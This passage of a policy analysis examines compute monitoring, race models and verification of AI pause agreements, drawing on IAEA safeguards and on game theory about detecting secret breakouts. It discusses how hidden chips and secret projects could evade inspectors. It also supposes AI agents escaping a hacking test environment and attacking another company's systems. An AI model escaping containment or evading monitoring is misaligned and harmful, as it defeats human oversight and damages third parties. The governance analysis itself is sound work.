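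Splitting hidden chips into isolated groups can therefore reduce the largest possible training run more than finding some of the chips. If inspectors found half of the 202,000 pooled chips, the largest possible run would fall by half. If they found none but somehow forced the owners to keep the chips in isolated groups of 1,000, it would fall by more than 99%. Each group would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

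The groups have to be isolated from one another, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that separate sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together over a network. About 40 such sites would hold the entire missing 1%. This is one reason the paper favors tracking chips over relying on finding secret data centers. But a hidden 1% spread among dozens of smugglers and companies with no common plan would be much less dangerous than the same chips held by one government.

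Monitoring a constant percentage of compute also leaves more of it hidden as the world builds more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in a year, from 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the hidden 1% would grow from 202,000 to 606,000. Inspectors would have to raise their coverage from 99% to about 99.7% in that year to keep the hidden amount from growing.

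### From coverage to prevention

Even when a dangerous project uses chips that inspectors cover, they still have to notice it, judge correctly that it is dangerous, and get somebody to stop it in time. Suppose 95% of dangerous projects fall within coverage. Inspectors notice 90% of those, judge 80% of the ones they notice correctly, and stop 90% of the ones they judge correctly. Then the share of dangerous projects they prevent is:

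0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 62%

These numbers are made up, but they show where extra effort would help. Raising coverage from 95% to 100% would increase the result by only three percentage points, to 65%, while improving judgement from 80% to 95% would raise it to 73%.

The 95% here is the share of dangerous projects covered, and coverage of projects may be much lower than coverage of chips. If violators sought out unregistered chips, so that only half of dangerous projects were covered, the result would drop to 32%, even with 95% of chips registered. However, long projects give inspectors more chances to catch a violation. If monthly checks are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching it, six checks have an 88% chance of catching it at least once.

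Violations are hard to identify because a forbidden project can resemble a permitted one, and an operator may have innocent reasons for secrecy. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. This requirement could cause delays when a project has to be stopped quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response should follow detection.

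Known chips can also be used to cause harm. Suppose a registered developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and the agents break out of the test environment and spend two days attacking another company's computers. A complete register of the world's chips would not prevent this, because the developer's chips would already be on it. A cap on training compute would not apply either, because the agents are being tested, not trained. To limit the damage, somebody would have to monitor the agents' activity and cut them off within hours.

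## How partial coverage changes the race

Suppose five developers are building dangerous AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 41%. Several governments then monitor four of the developers closely enough to cut each one's risk to 1%, but they have no power over the fifth. The total now depends on what the fifth developer does:

| Situation | Calculation | Total risk |
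|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitors anyone | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
| Four at 1%, the fifth stays at 10% | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9 | 13.5% |
| Four at 1%, the fifth slows down, to 5% | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.95 | 9% |
| Four at 1%, the fifth takes a 40% risk | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.6 | 42% |
| All five at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 5% |

Monitoring four of the five developers removes two thirds of the total risk if the fifth carries on as before. But if the fifth raises its own risk above about 38.5%, nearly four times its starting level, the total risk is higher than with no monitoring.

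The 40% case involves displacement, in which dangerous activity moves from the actors or places a measure covers to those it does not. Investors, engineers and customers might leave the four restrained developers for the fifth. The fifth might also drop its safety tests once it had a chance of taking the lead. Something similar may already have happened with chips. The US restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can legally rent them abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the White House says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its leading model, Kimi K3, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

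The fifth developer might also slow down if it was hurrying only because the others were. Its reaction in the table is made up, but economists and political scientists have built models that derive such reactions from what each side wants and knows.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

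Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning safely is worth s × e more than watching a rival do so, which makes the expected gain ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Gain and cost balance at:

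s = µ / (e × n)

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, s is one half and the risk of disaster is 50%. For five such teams, the risk is 80%.

Monitoring could tell the teams more about each other, and in this model that often makes things worse. The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
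| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to compete. A leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. But when the teams are less hostile, e is lower, and a small lead is enough to make the leader careful. This is why, in the last row, publishing both capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own.

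In this model the highest score always wins, whereas luck plays a large part in real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' performance levels (capability minus safety, as before), the first state's chance of winning is:

P = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

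The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect can outweigh the first only when the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below. Risk is lowest, or at least no higher than with private knowledge, when states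 don't know their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races, though these cases don't test their model. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and the US hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. In the race to build long-range missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of an arsenal that he kept secret. The Americans believed they were far behind and built as fast as they could, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the US might not have raced if the Soviets had shown that they really had a large lead. But after the US learned that it was far ahead, it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states relax when they see a wide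 gap.

Compute monitoring would reveal how many chips each side has, which is a fair guide to capability. If monitors published these counts without limiting anybody, they might create a dangerous situation in which close rivals know they are close. AI may also be a fairly decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when it is clear how research effort turns into success, as when a technology improves on an existing one. AI may meet this condition, since larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably.

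However, both models consider only information about what a rival can do, not about which precautions it is taking. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped its large training runs provides the second kind. Neither model includes an agreement to stop, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could let teams escape the equilibrium. A monitoring body could keep the benefit of inspection and avoid some of the danger by reporting only whether a party broke the rules, not how far its research had progressed.

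Partial coverage can also shrink the leader's lead. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the race is extremely decisive, and everyone knows that the leader is 0.6 ahead. The leader's safety level is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 67%. If a limit that binds only the leader cuts its lead to 0.3 but leaves it free to choose its precautions, its safety level falls to 33%. A cap on the leader's computing power could therefore make the leader more reckless with the computing power it still had, unless the cap came with safety requirements.

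In the races described so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests before the race ends. Each state's own caution then protects it less, because the other state controls part of the danger, and both take fewer precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions affect the risk equally and enmity is 0.9, the formula for states that know neither side's capability gives a safety level only 55% as high as when only the winner's precautions matter, provided that the winner-only level was below its maximum. A monitoring scheme that leaves out the likely loser could miss much of the danger.

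### What a pause achieves while a rival keeps going

Gan's 2026 model of a leader and a follower includes time, unlike the race models so far, so it can show what happens if one side stops for a year. It measures capability from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Progress accelerates as AI helps with the research, so the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second about three. Three quarters of the danger lies in the second half.

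The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of its gap to the leader

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start but shrinks as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A follower six months behind therefore needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

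A simplified version shows why. If the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, the gap at the start is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the time to catch up is:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If the leader pauses, the follower catches up after a time T. With no diffusion, T equals the leader's original lead. When diffusion starts out about 3.9 times as large as the follower's own research, T is twice that lead. The follower's reliance on the leader therefore gives the leader more time to pause, although the pause still has to end. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone.

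In the model, both countries' systems carry risk, and safety research reduces it. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. Gan calculates the chance of a catastrophe under two assumptions. In one, the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other's. In the other, the danger continues until both countries have finished.

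| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months, with safety research | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

If the first arrival ends the danger, a one-sided pause of 12 months reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual one. The follower is still behind for most of that year, while the leader puts its research compute into safety. But after 12 months the leader has to restart or let the follower overtake it. A mutual pause can last longer, and the extra year lowers the risk from 27% to 7%.

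Most of the benefit comes from what the leader does during the pause. If the leader pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers, with none for research or safety, the risk is 71%, not much lower than if it keeps racing. By the model's formulas, moving the whole research budget into safety slightly more than doubles the speed of learning, and a year at that speed multiplies all later hazards by about 0.11.

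The second column, which assumes the first arrival doesn't end the danger, is much less encouraging. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower still has to complete its own takeoff with weaker safety knowledge. Sharing the leader's knowledge would help a lot. After a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk falls from 94% to 62% if the follower does safety research as productively as the leader, and to 47% if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A partial agreement whose members publish their safety methods could therefore reduce the risk from a developer it does not bind.

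Some limits on the leader can increase global risk. Gan tests a ceiling that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a set level, and a lag rule that lets AI research use only models from some months earlier. When the calculation leaves out the follower, the ceiling reduces the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag rule reduces it to 68%. When the follower is racing and the danger ends at the first arrival, the ceiling increases the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag rule increases it to 87%.

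The problem with both rules is that they slow the leader near the end, when AI is most capable and dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The follower's part of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-model rule. Other limits do better. If the leader devotes 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the delay is spread over the whole period and the global risk is 41%. If it keeps racing but raises safety research to 25% by taking compute from its customers, the risk is 57% and its lead doesn't shrink.

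These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also assumed that the follower learns about safety more slowly. The 81% for diffusion was chosen to fit the lag and catch-up time, not measured. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk with a one-sided pause rises from 29% to 49%, even when the leader picks the best moment, and a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 26% risk.

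The follower in this model never reacts to the leader's pause, whether by speeding up, recruiting the leader's idle engineers, or relaxing because the pressure is off, so the results leave out displacement. The figures for mutual pauses assume that both countries comply, which Gan examines separately in a game about secret advances. In the model, a pause by one country can remove a large part of the risk under some assumptions and very little under others, even when inspectors cover the same number of chips.

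### The argument that partial coverage is worthless

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for near-complete coverage in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Artificial superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to learn how to control it before somebody builds it.

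They write that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two powers to lead a coalition that brings in every other potential developer or suppresses the work of those that don't join.

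From here it is a short step to the view that anything less than complete coverage is worthless. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Whoever builds the dangerous system first will cause the catastrophe.
2. If the covered developers stop, an uncovered one will build it.
3. The time gained before that happens has no value.

The MIRI researchers do not go this far. They propose introducing their agreement in stages, and they expect a coalition led by the US and China to be strong enough to deal with the remaining countries. But arguments against partial measures often use these premises, so we should examine how much depends on each.

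Suppose unrestrained development has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a measure stops every covered developer until researchers know how to build the system safely. The remaining risk is the chance that an uncovered developer builds the system before then, multiplied by the chance that doing so causes a catastrophe. If these chances are 60% and 70%, the risk falls to 42%, even though the uncovered developer is more reckless than average. If the first chance is 90% instead, the risk rises to 63%. In the all-or-nothing argument, both chances are at or near 100%.

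The first premise is plausible if nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, because then it hardly matters who builds it. But people who put the danger at 10% or 50% have to care who builds it first and how careful the builder is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome depends entirely on the winner's safety level. The premise also ignores what happens after the first superintelligence is built. Whether a careful winner could stop later, more reckless projects is uncertain, and changing this assumption alone moves Gan's estimate for a two-year mutual pause from 7% to 79%.

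Many followers depend on the leaders for ideas, chips and the outputs of finished models. The second premise ignores this and treats followers as if they could continue alone at the same speed. Chinese companies, for example, train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that preventing this could add about seven months to the US lead, though American companies have an obvious interest in that number. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Such a follower would slow sharply once it had caught up with a halted leader and had nothing left to copy.

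The six months and the couple of years in MIRI's argument are estimates of how long it would take to reach the point where the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

A lagging developer may also choose not to use a risky technology it already has. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This is little reassurance if the leader has stopped advancing, because its rival can then catch up.

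The second premise becomes more convincing over a longer period. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, and it expects dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually. Theft of a leading developer's model could speed this up, and companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing one. A partial measure that works for two years may therefore fail within ten.

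The time gained does little good unless people use it, as the 71% risk after a pause without safety research suggests. Even a few months might help with some dangers. The Institute for Progress expected that by the end of 2026, Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. It estimated that this gave the US about four months to strengthen its defences, for example by finding and repairing flaws in widely used software.

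Superintelligence is harder to prepare for. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, and if they are right, a two-year delay would probably end before researchers had solved the safety problem. If five years of concentrated work were enough, two extra years would be a large part of the time needed. People who agree about how fast followers would catch up can therefore still disagree about partial measures if they disagree about how difficult the safety research is.

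Partial coverage can also reduce the number of teams in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with e = 1 and µ = 1, going from five teams to two reduces the risk from 80% to 50% if no team knows any team's capability, and from 83% to 67% if every team knows all of them. However, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win. These figures also depend on all teams being alike. If monitoring removes the three most careful developers, the two that remain may be more dangerous than the original five.

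Together, these replies refute the claim that partial coverage is always worthless, but they don't show that any particular partial measure helps. A measure is most likely to help if it covers the developers whom others copy, if those developers use the time for safety research, and if uncovered developers can't easily get more chips.

### The case for limited preparation

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The Institute for Progress examined the letter's claims and found some empirical support for rapid automation of AI research, while the dangers are plausible but poorly understood. It recommends preparing to slow the riskiest work, but not slowing it yet.

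Under its version of pacing, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter account of the proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They worry especially that governments would regulate badly.

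Because of this doubt, the Institute for Progress favors measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. One is better technology for verifying what chips are doing, which governments could not quickly invent in an emergency. With today's methods, the institute argues, a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centers, so an attempt to slow one dangerous kind of research could end up stopping nearly everything. The institute also wants the government to keep a registry of AI chips and develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help.

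Another of its criteria, meant to avoid displacement, is that a measure should not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The US could enforce limits on its own companies now by threatening legal action, but Chinese companies would gain on them. The Institute for Progress therefore wants to extend the American lead first. It estimates the lead at about eight months and thinks tighter chip controls, less distillation and better protection against theft might stretch it to more than two years in the best case.

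That best case is optimistic. Eight months plus the seven from preventing distillation makes 15, so it would take at least nine more. Those would have to come mainly from chip controls, since protection against theft mostly preserves the existing lead, and the Institute for Progress says chip controls would add "several months". Tighter controls could also increase enmity between the two countries, which always reduces precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

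A longer lead also does little to reduce risk unless the leader uses the extra time for safety. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion, the risk falls from 29% to 25% if the leader still pauses for 12 months, and to 18% if the leader uses the wider lead to pause for 15 months. But American companies are racing one another as well as China. A company two years ahead of Chinese developers would not have two years to spare if its closest American rival were only a few weeks behind.

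## Deterring secret development

If two countries agree to pause AI development, each would gain by continuing in secret while the other stopped, so the agreement has to make cheating unattractive. Inspectors can sometimes deter cheating even if they would probably miss a secret project, because a government considering cheating has to weigh the possible gains against the possible losses.

### How a small chance of detection can deter

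Imagine that a train ticket costs €3, and that a passenger without one pays €60 instead if an inspector comes. A passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket when the chance of an inspection is above 5%, since the expected fine is then higher than the fare. More generally, a party has no reason to cheat when:

p ≥ b / (b + f)

Here p is the chance of detection, b is the gain from cheating undetected, and f is the loss if inspectors detect it, both compared with complying. For the passenger, b is 3 and f is 57, so the minimum chance of detection is 5%. With a larger loss, a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But if a detected cheat ended up no worse off than an honest passenger, f would be zero and only certain detection would deter cheating.

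Inspectors also choose whether to inspect, which makes the problem what game theorists call an inspection game. Inspections cost money, so if every passenger bought a ticket, the railway would stop sending inspectors, and passengers would then stop buying tickets. In equilibrium, the railway inspects at random and some passengers still travel without a ticket. The railway can do better by publicly committing to inspect slightly more than 5% of journeys, after which every passenger who calculates the expected cost of cheating will buy a ticket. A treaty that fixes the amount of monitoring in advance works the same way. Gan cites Avenhaus and Canty's 1996 book *Compliance Quantified* as earlier work that used game theory to study verification, including how quickly inspectors need to detect a violation.

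### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under its standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in a 1980 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, these checks are meant to provide "timely detection" of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

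In 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers to give these words a definite meaning. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn the material into metal bomb components, assuming that the country has already prepared everything else. The group recommended that inspectors detect a diversion in about the same time. The table combines conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary with the detection goals in force in 2005:

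| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these metals | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

According to the 1980 article, the agency usually sought a detection probability of at least 90%, and most often 95%. These figures were guidelines for planning inspections and did not guarantee that rate of detection.

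Inspectors could meet their detection goals and still be too late, a weakness that matters for AI too. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) points out that the one-month goal is longer than the 7–10 days needed to make bomb components from metal. Cochran considers this conversion time realistic because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop the project, since the agency's staff would hardly have time to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Resistance from member countries and a lack of resources also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

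Nuclear safeguards were always meant mainly to provide evidence that countries were keeping their obligations. An IAEA booklet from around 1982 describes this as their chief value and calls deterrence a "subsidiary purpose". Most members had no wish to cheat and wanted to prove it. Safeguards were less effective against a country that did want to cheat. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that they concentrated on declared sites and largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, which came to light in 1991. Even a 95% chance of detecting cheating at declared sites is of little use if a country cheats elsewhere.

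The AI counterpart of a significant quantity is the number of hidden chips that could complete a forbidden training run, and the counterpart of conversion time is the time a secret project needs to gain a decisive lead.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan's game involves two countries that each choose to pause AI development or to advance it secretly. Its payoffs put a value on each outcome:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
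|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs are based on assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. It expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance, and all of it if it alone advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance, or breakout, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

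Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that verification can turn such deadlocks into workable compromises. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible partly because governments had developed new ways to verify missiles.

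In the game, monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month if a country cheats. The response window, w, is how many months its rival has to act. The chance of detecting the breakout within the window is:

p = 1 − exp(−m × w)

If the rival learns of the breakout in time, it restarts its own development, and the cheat gets the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay when:

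exp(−m × w) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−m × w)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383 / w. With a 12-month window, about 0.032 findings a month are enough. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to notice a secret project and would have only a 32% chance of noticing it within the window.

The train-ticket formula gives the same answer. A country gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if its rival catches it, so deterring it requires a 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 32% chance of detection. A modest chance is enough because the country has about twice as much to lose as to gain.

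Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Each country values the agreement at 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, an agreement is therefore possible if monitoring produces between 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month.

### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

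A country that cheats despite the minimum monitoring still has a 68% chance of success. The formula also shows what more monitoring would achieve. The probabilities and cost in the second row, and all the figures in the third except the 5% target, are arithmetic from Gan's formula and assumed cost:

| Findings a month | Chance of detection within 12 months | Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Cost to each country |
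|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032, the least that deters | 32% | 68% | 0.86 |
| 0.056, the most the countries will pay for | 49% | 51% | 1.5 |
| 0.25, enough to hold success to 5% | 95% | 5% | 6.7 |

Even with the most monitoring that the two countries would agree to, an attempted breakout would more likely than not go undetected. To reach the 95% chance of detection that the IAEA usually sought, they would have to spend about four and a half times what the agreement is worth to them. However, the cost of 27 is made up, so cheaper technology could change this result.

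Deterrence, as defined earlier, makes a breakout less likely but leaves the same route open to a country that decides to cheat. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a government cheats anyway, perhaps because a new leader cares more about winning. If each attempt has a 68% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful breakout in ten years is about 29%. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the ten-year chance is about 2.5%. Monitoring that barely deters cheating is therefore good enough only if governments almost never miscalculate or change their minds.

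Catching a cheat does not restore safety either. In Gan's game, players punish cheating by returning to the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Why the response window shrinks

The IAEA's conversion times have hardly changed since 1980 because they depend on chemistry and metalworking. The equivalent time for AI shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts a year into the pause has about four times as much computing power as one that starts on the first day.

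| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Chance of success if monitoring never increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 68% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 72% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 76% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 80% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 83% |

The last column, calculated from the same formula, shows that if the treaty fixed the monitoring rate at the level that was just sufficient on the first day, cheating would become worthwhile almost immediately.

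If the countries instead increase monitoring as the window shrinks, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth when the window falls to 6.9 months, which gives the 18.9-month limit mentioned earlier. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

A fixed deadline for detection has a similar problem. A one-year deadline would match the 12 months that a secret project would need to overtake the leader if it began at the start of the pause. But a project that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, so inspectors who found it after ten months would meet their deadline and still be too late. Cochran raised the same kind of objection to the one-month nuclear goal.

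How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. A cheat who started after that could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends, so the game no longer applies. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its development after a finding, or if there is no such delay but computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

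A follower that was also six months behind, but had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing from it, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries would never reach an agreement at the assumed cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. Cheaper monitoring may therefore matter most for closely matched rivals.

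The countries can make the agreement last longer by promising to do the same amount of safety research and letting each other verify it. This makes a mutual pause safer and cheating less tempting. In Gan's example, the agreement then ends at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Small changes in these values can decide whether an agreement is possible. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, deterring it would require a 50% chance of detection. That would take 0.058 findings a month, just above the 0.056 that the countries will pay for, so the agreement would fail on its first day. If the leader expected to win 55% of the strategic control in a race and the follower 45%, the follower would have less to gain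 from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8. An agreement that the countries expected to renew many times could be easier to keep, since a country that cheated would also lose the benefits of future cooperation.

The follower's breakout in this game would also give it only a temporary lead. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the whole 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen frontier. But the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it for military purposes before the leader restarted. If only finishing first mattered, a follower in this example would have little reason to cheat.

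Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks it is to get caught, and it can be wrong about that. A government that put the chance at 15% would expect a payoff of 0.85 × 3.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 2.87 from cheating, compared with 2.5 from complying. It would cheat even if the true chance were 32%. Governments are also not the single decision-makers that the game assumes. A military agency or a company might start a secret project without the approval of the leaders who signed the treaty, and the people running it might care much more about success than about the penalty to their country.

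Gan assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. For nuclear inspections, the IAEA's advisers set a target for the probability of false alarms as well as one for the probability of detection. If the chance of a false alarm were only 1% a month, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one during a 36-month pause, and each could restart the race between two countries that had both complied. If false alarms taught governments to ignore doubtful findings, monitoring would be less of a deterrent to real cheating.

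The threat to restart must also be believable. When a country discovers a breakout in Gan's game, restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so it restarts. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race were 60% instead of 40%, restarting would give it only 0.4, and it would rather wait. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival from breaking out.

Governments that consider a race extremely dangerous may therefore find it harder to deter each other. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher race risk from his own simulation, the leader's threat to race is not credible until 6.1 months into the pause, when safety research has made a race survivable enough to be worth joining. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development is much less dangerous, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so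 little that the agreement fails almost immediately. A penalty other than racing, such as sanctions, might avoid the problem, but the game does not include one.

Even when every condition holds, both countries may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too, so the agreement depends partly on trust. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that is certain its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating, and any doubt makes cheating the better choice. With more monitoring, complying can be the better choice despite some doubt. The same payoffs imply that, at 0.056 findings a month and with a 12-month window for each side, a country does better by complying if it thinks its rival is at least 36% likely to comply.

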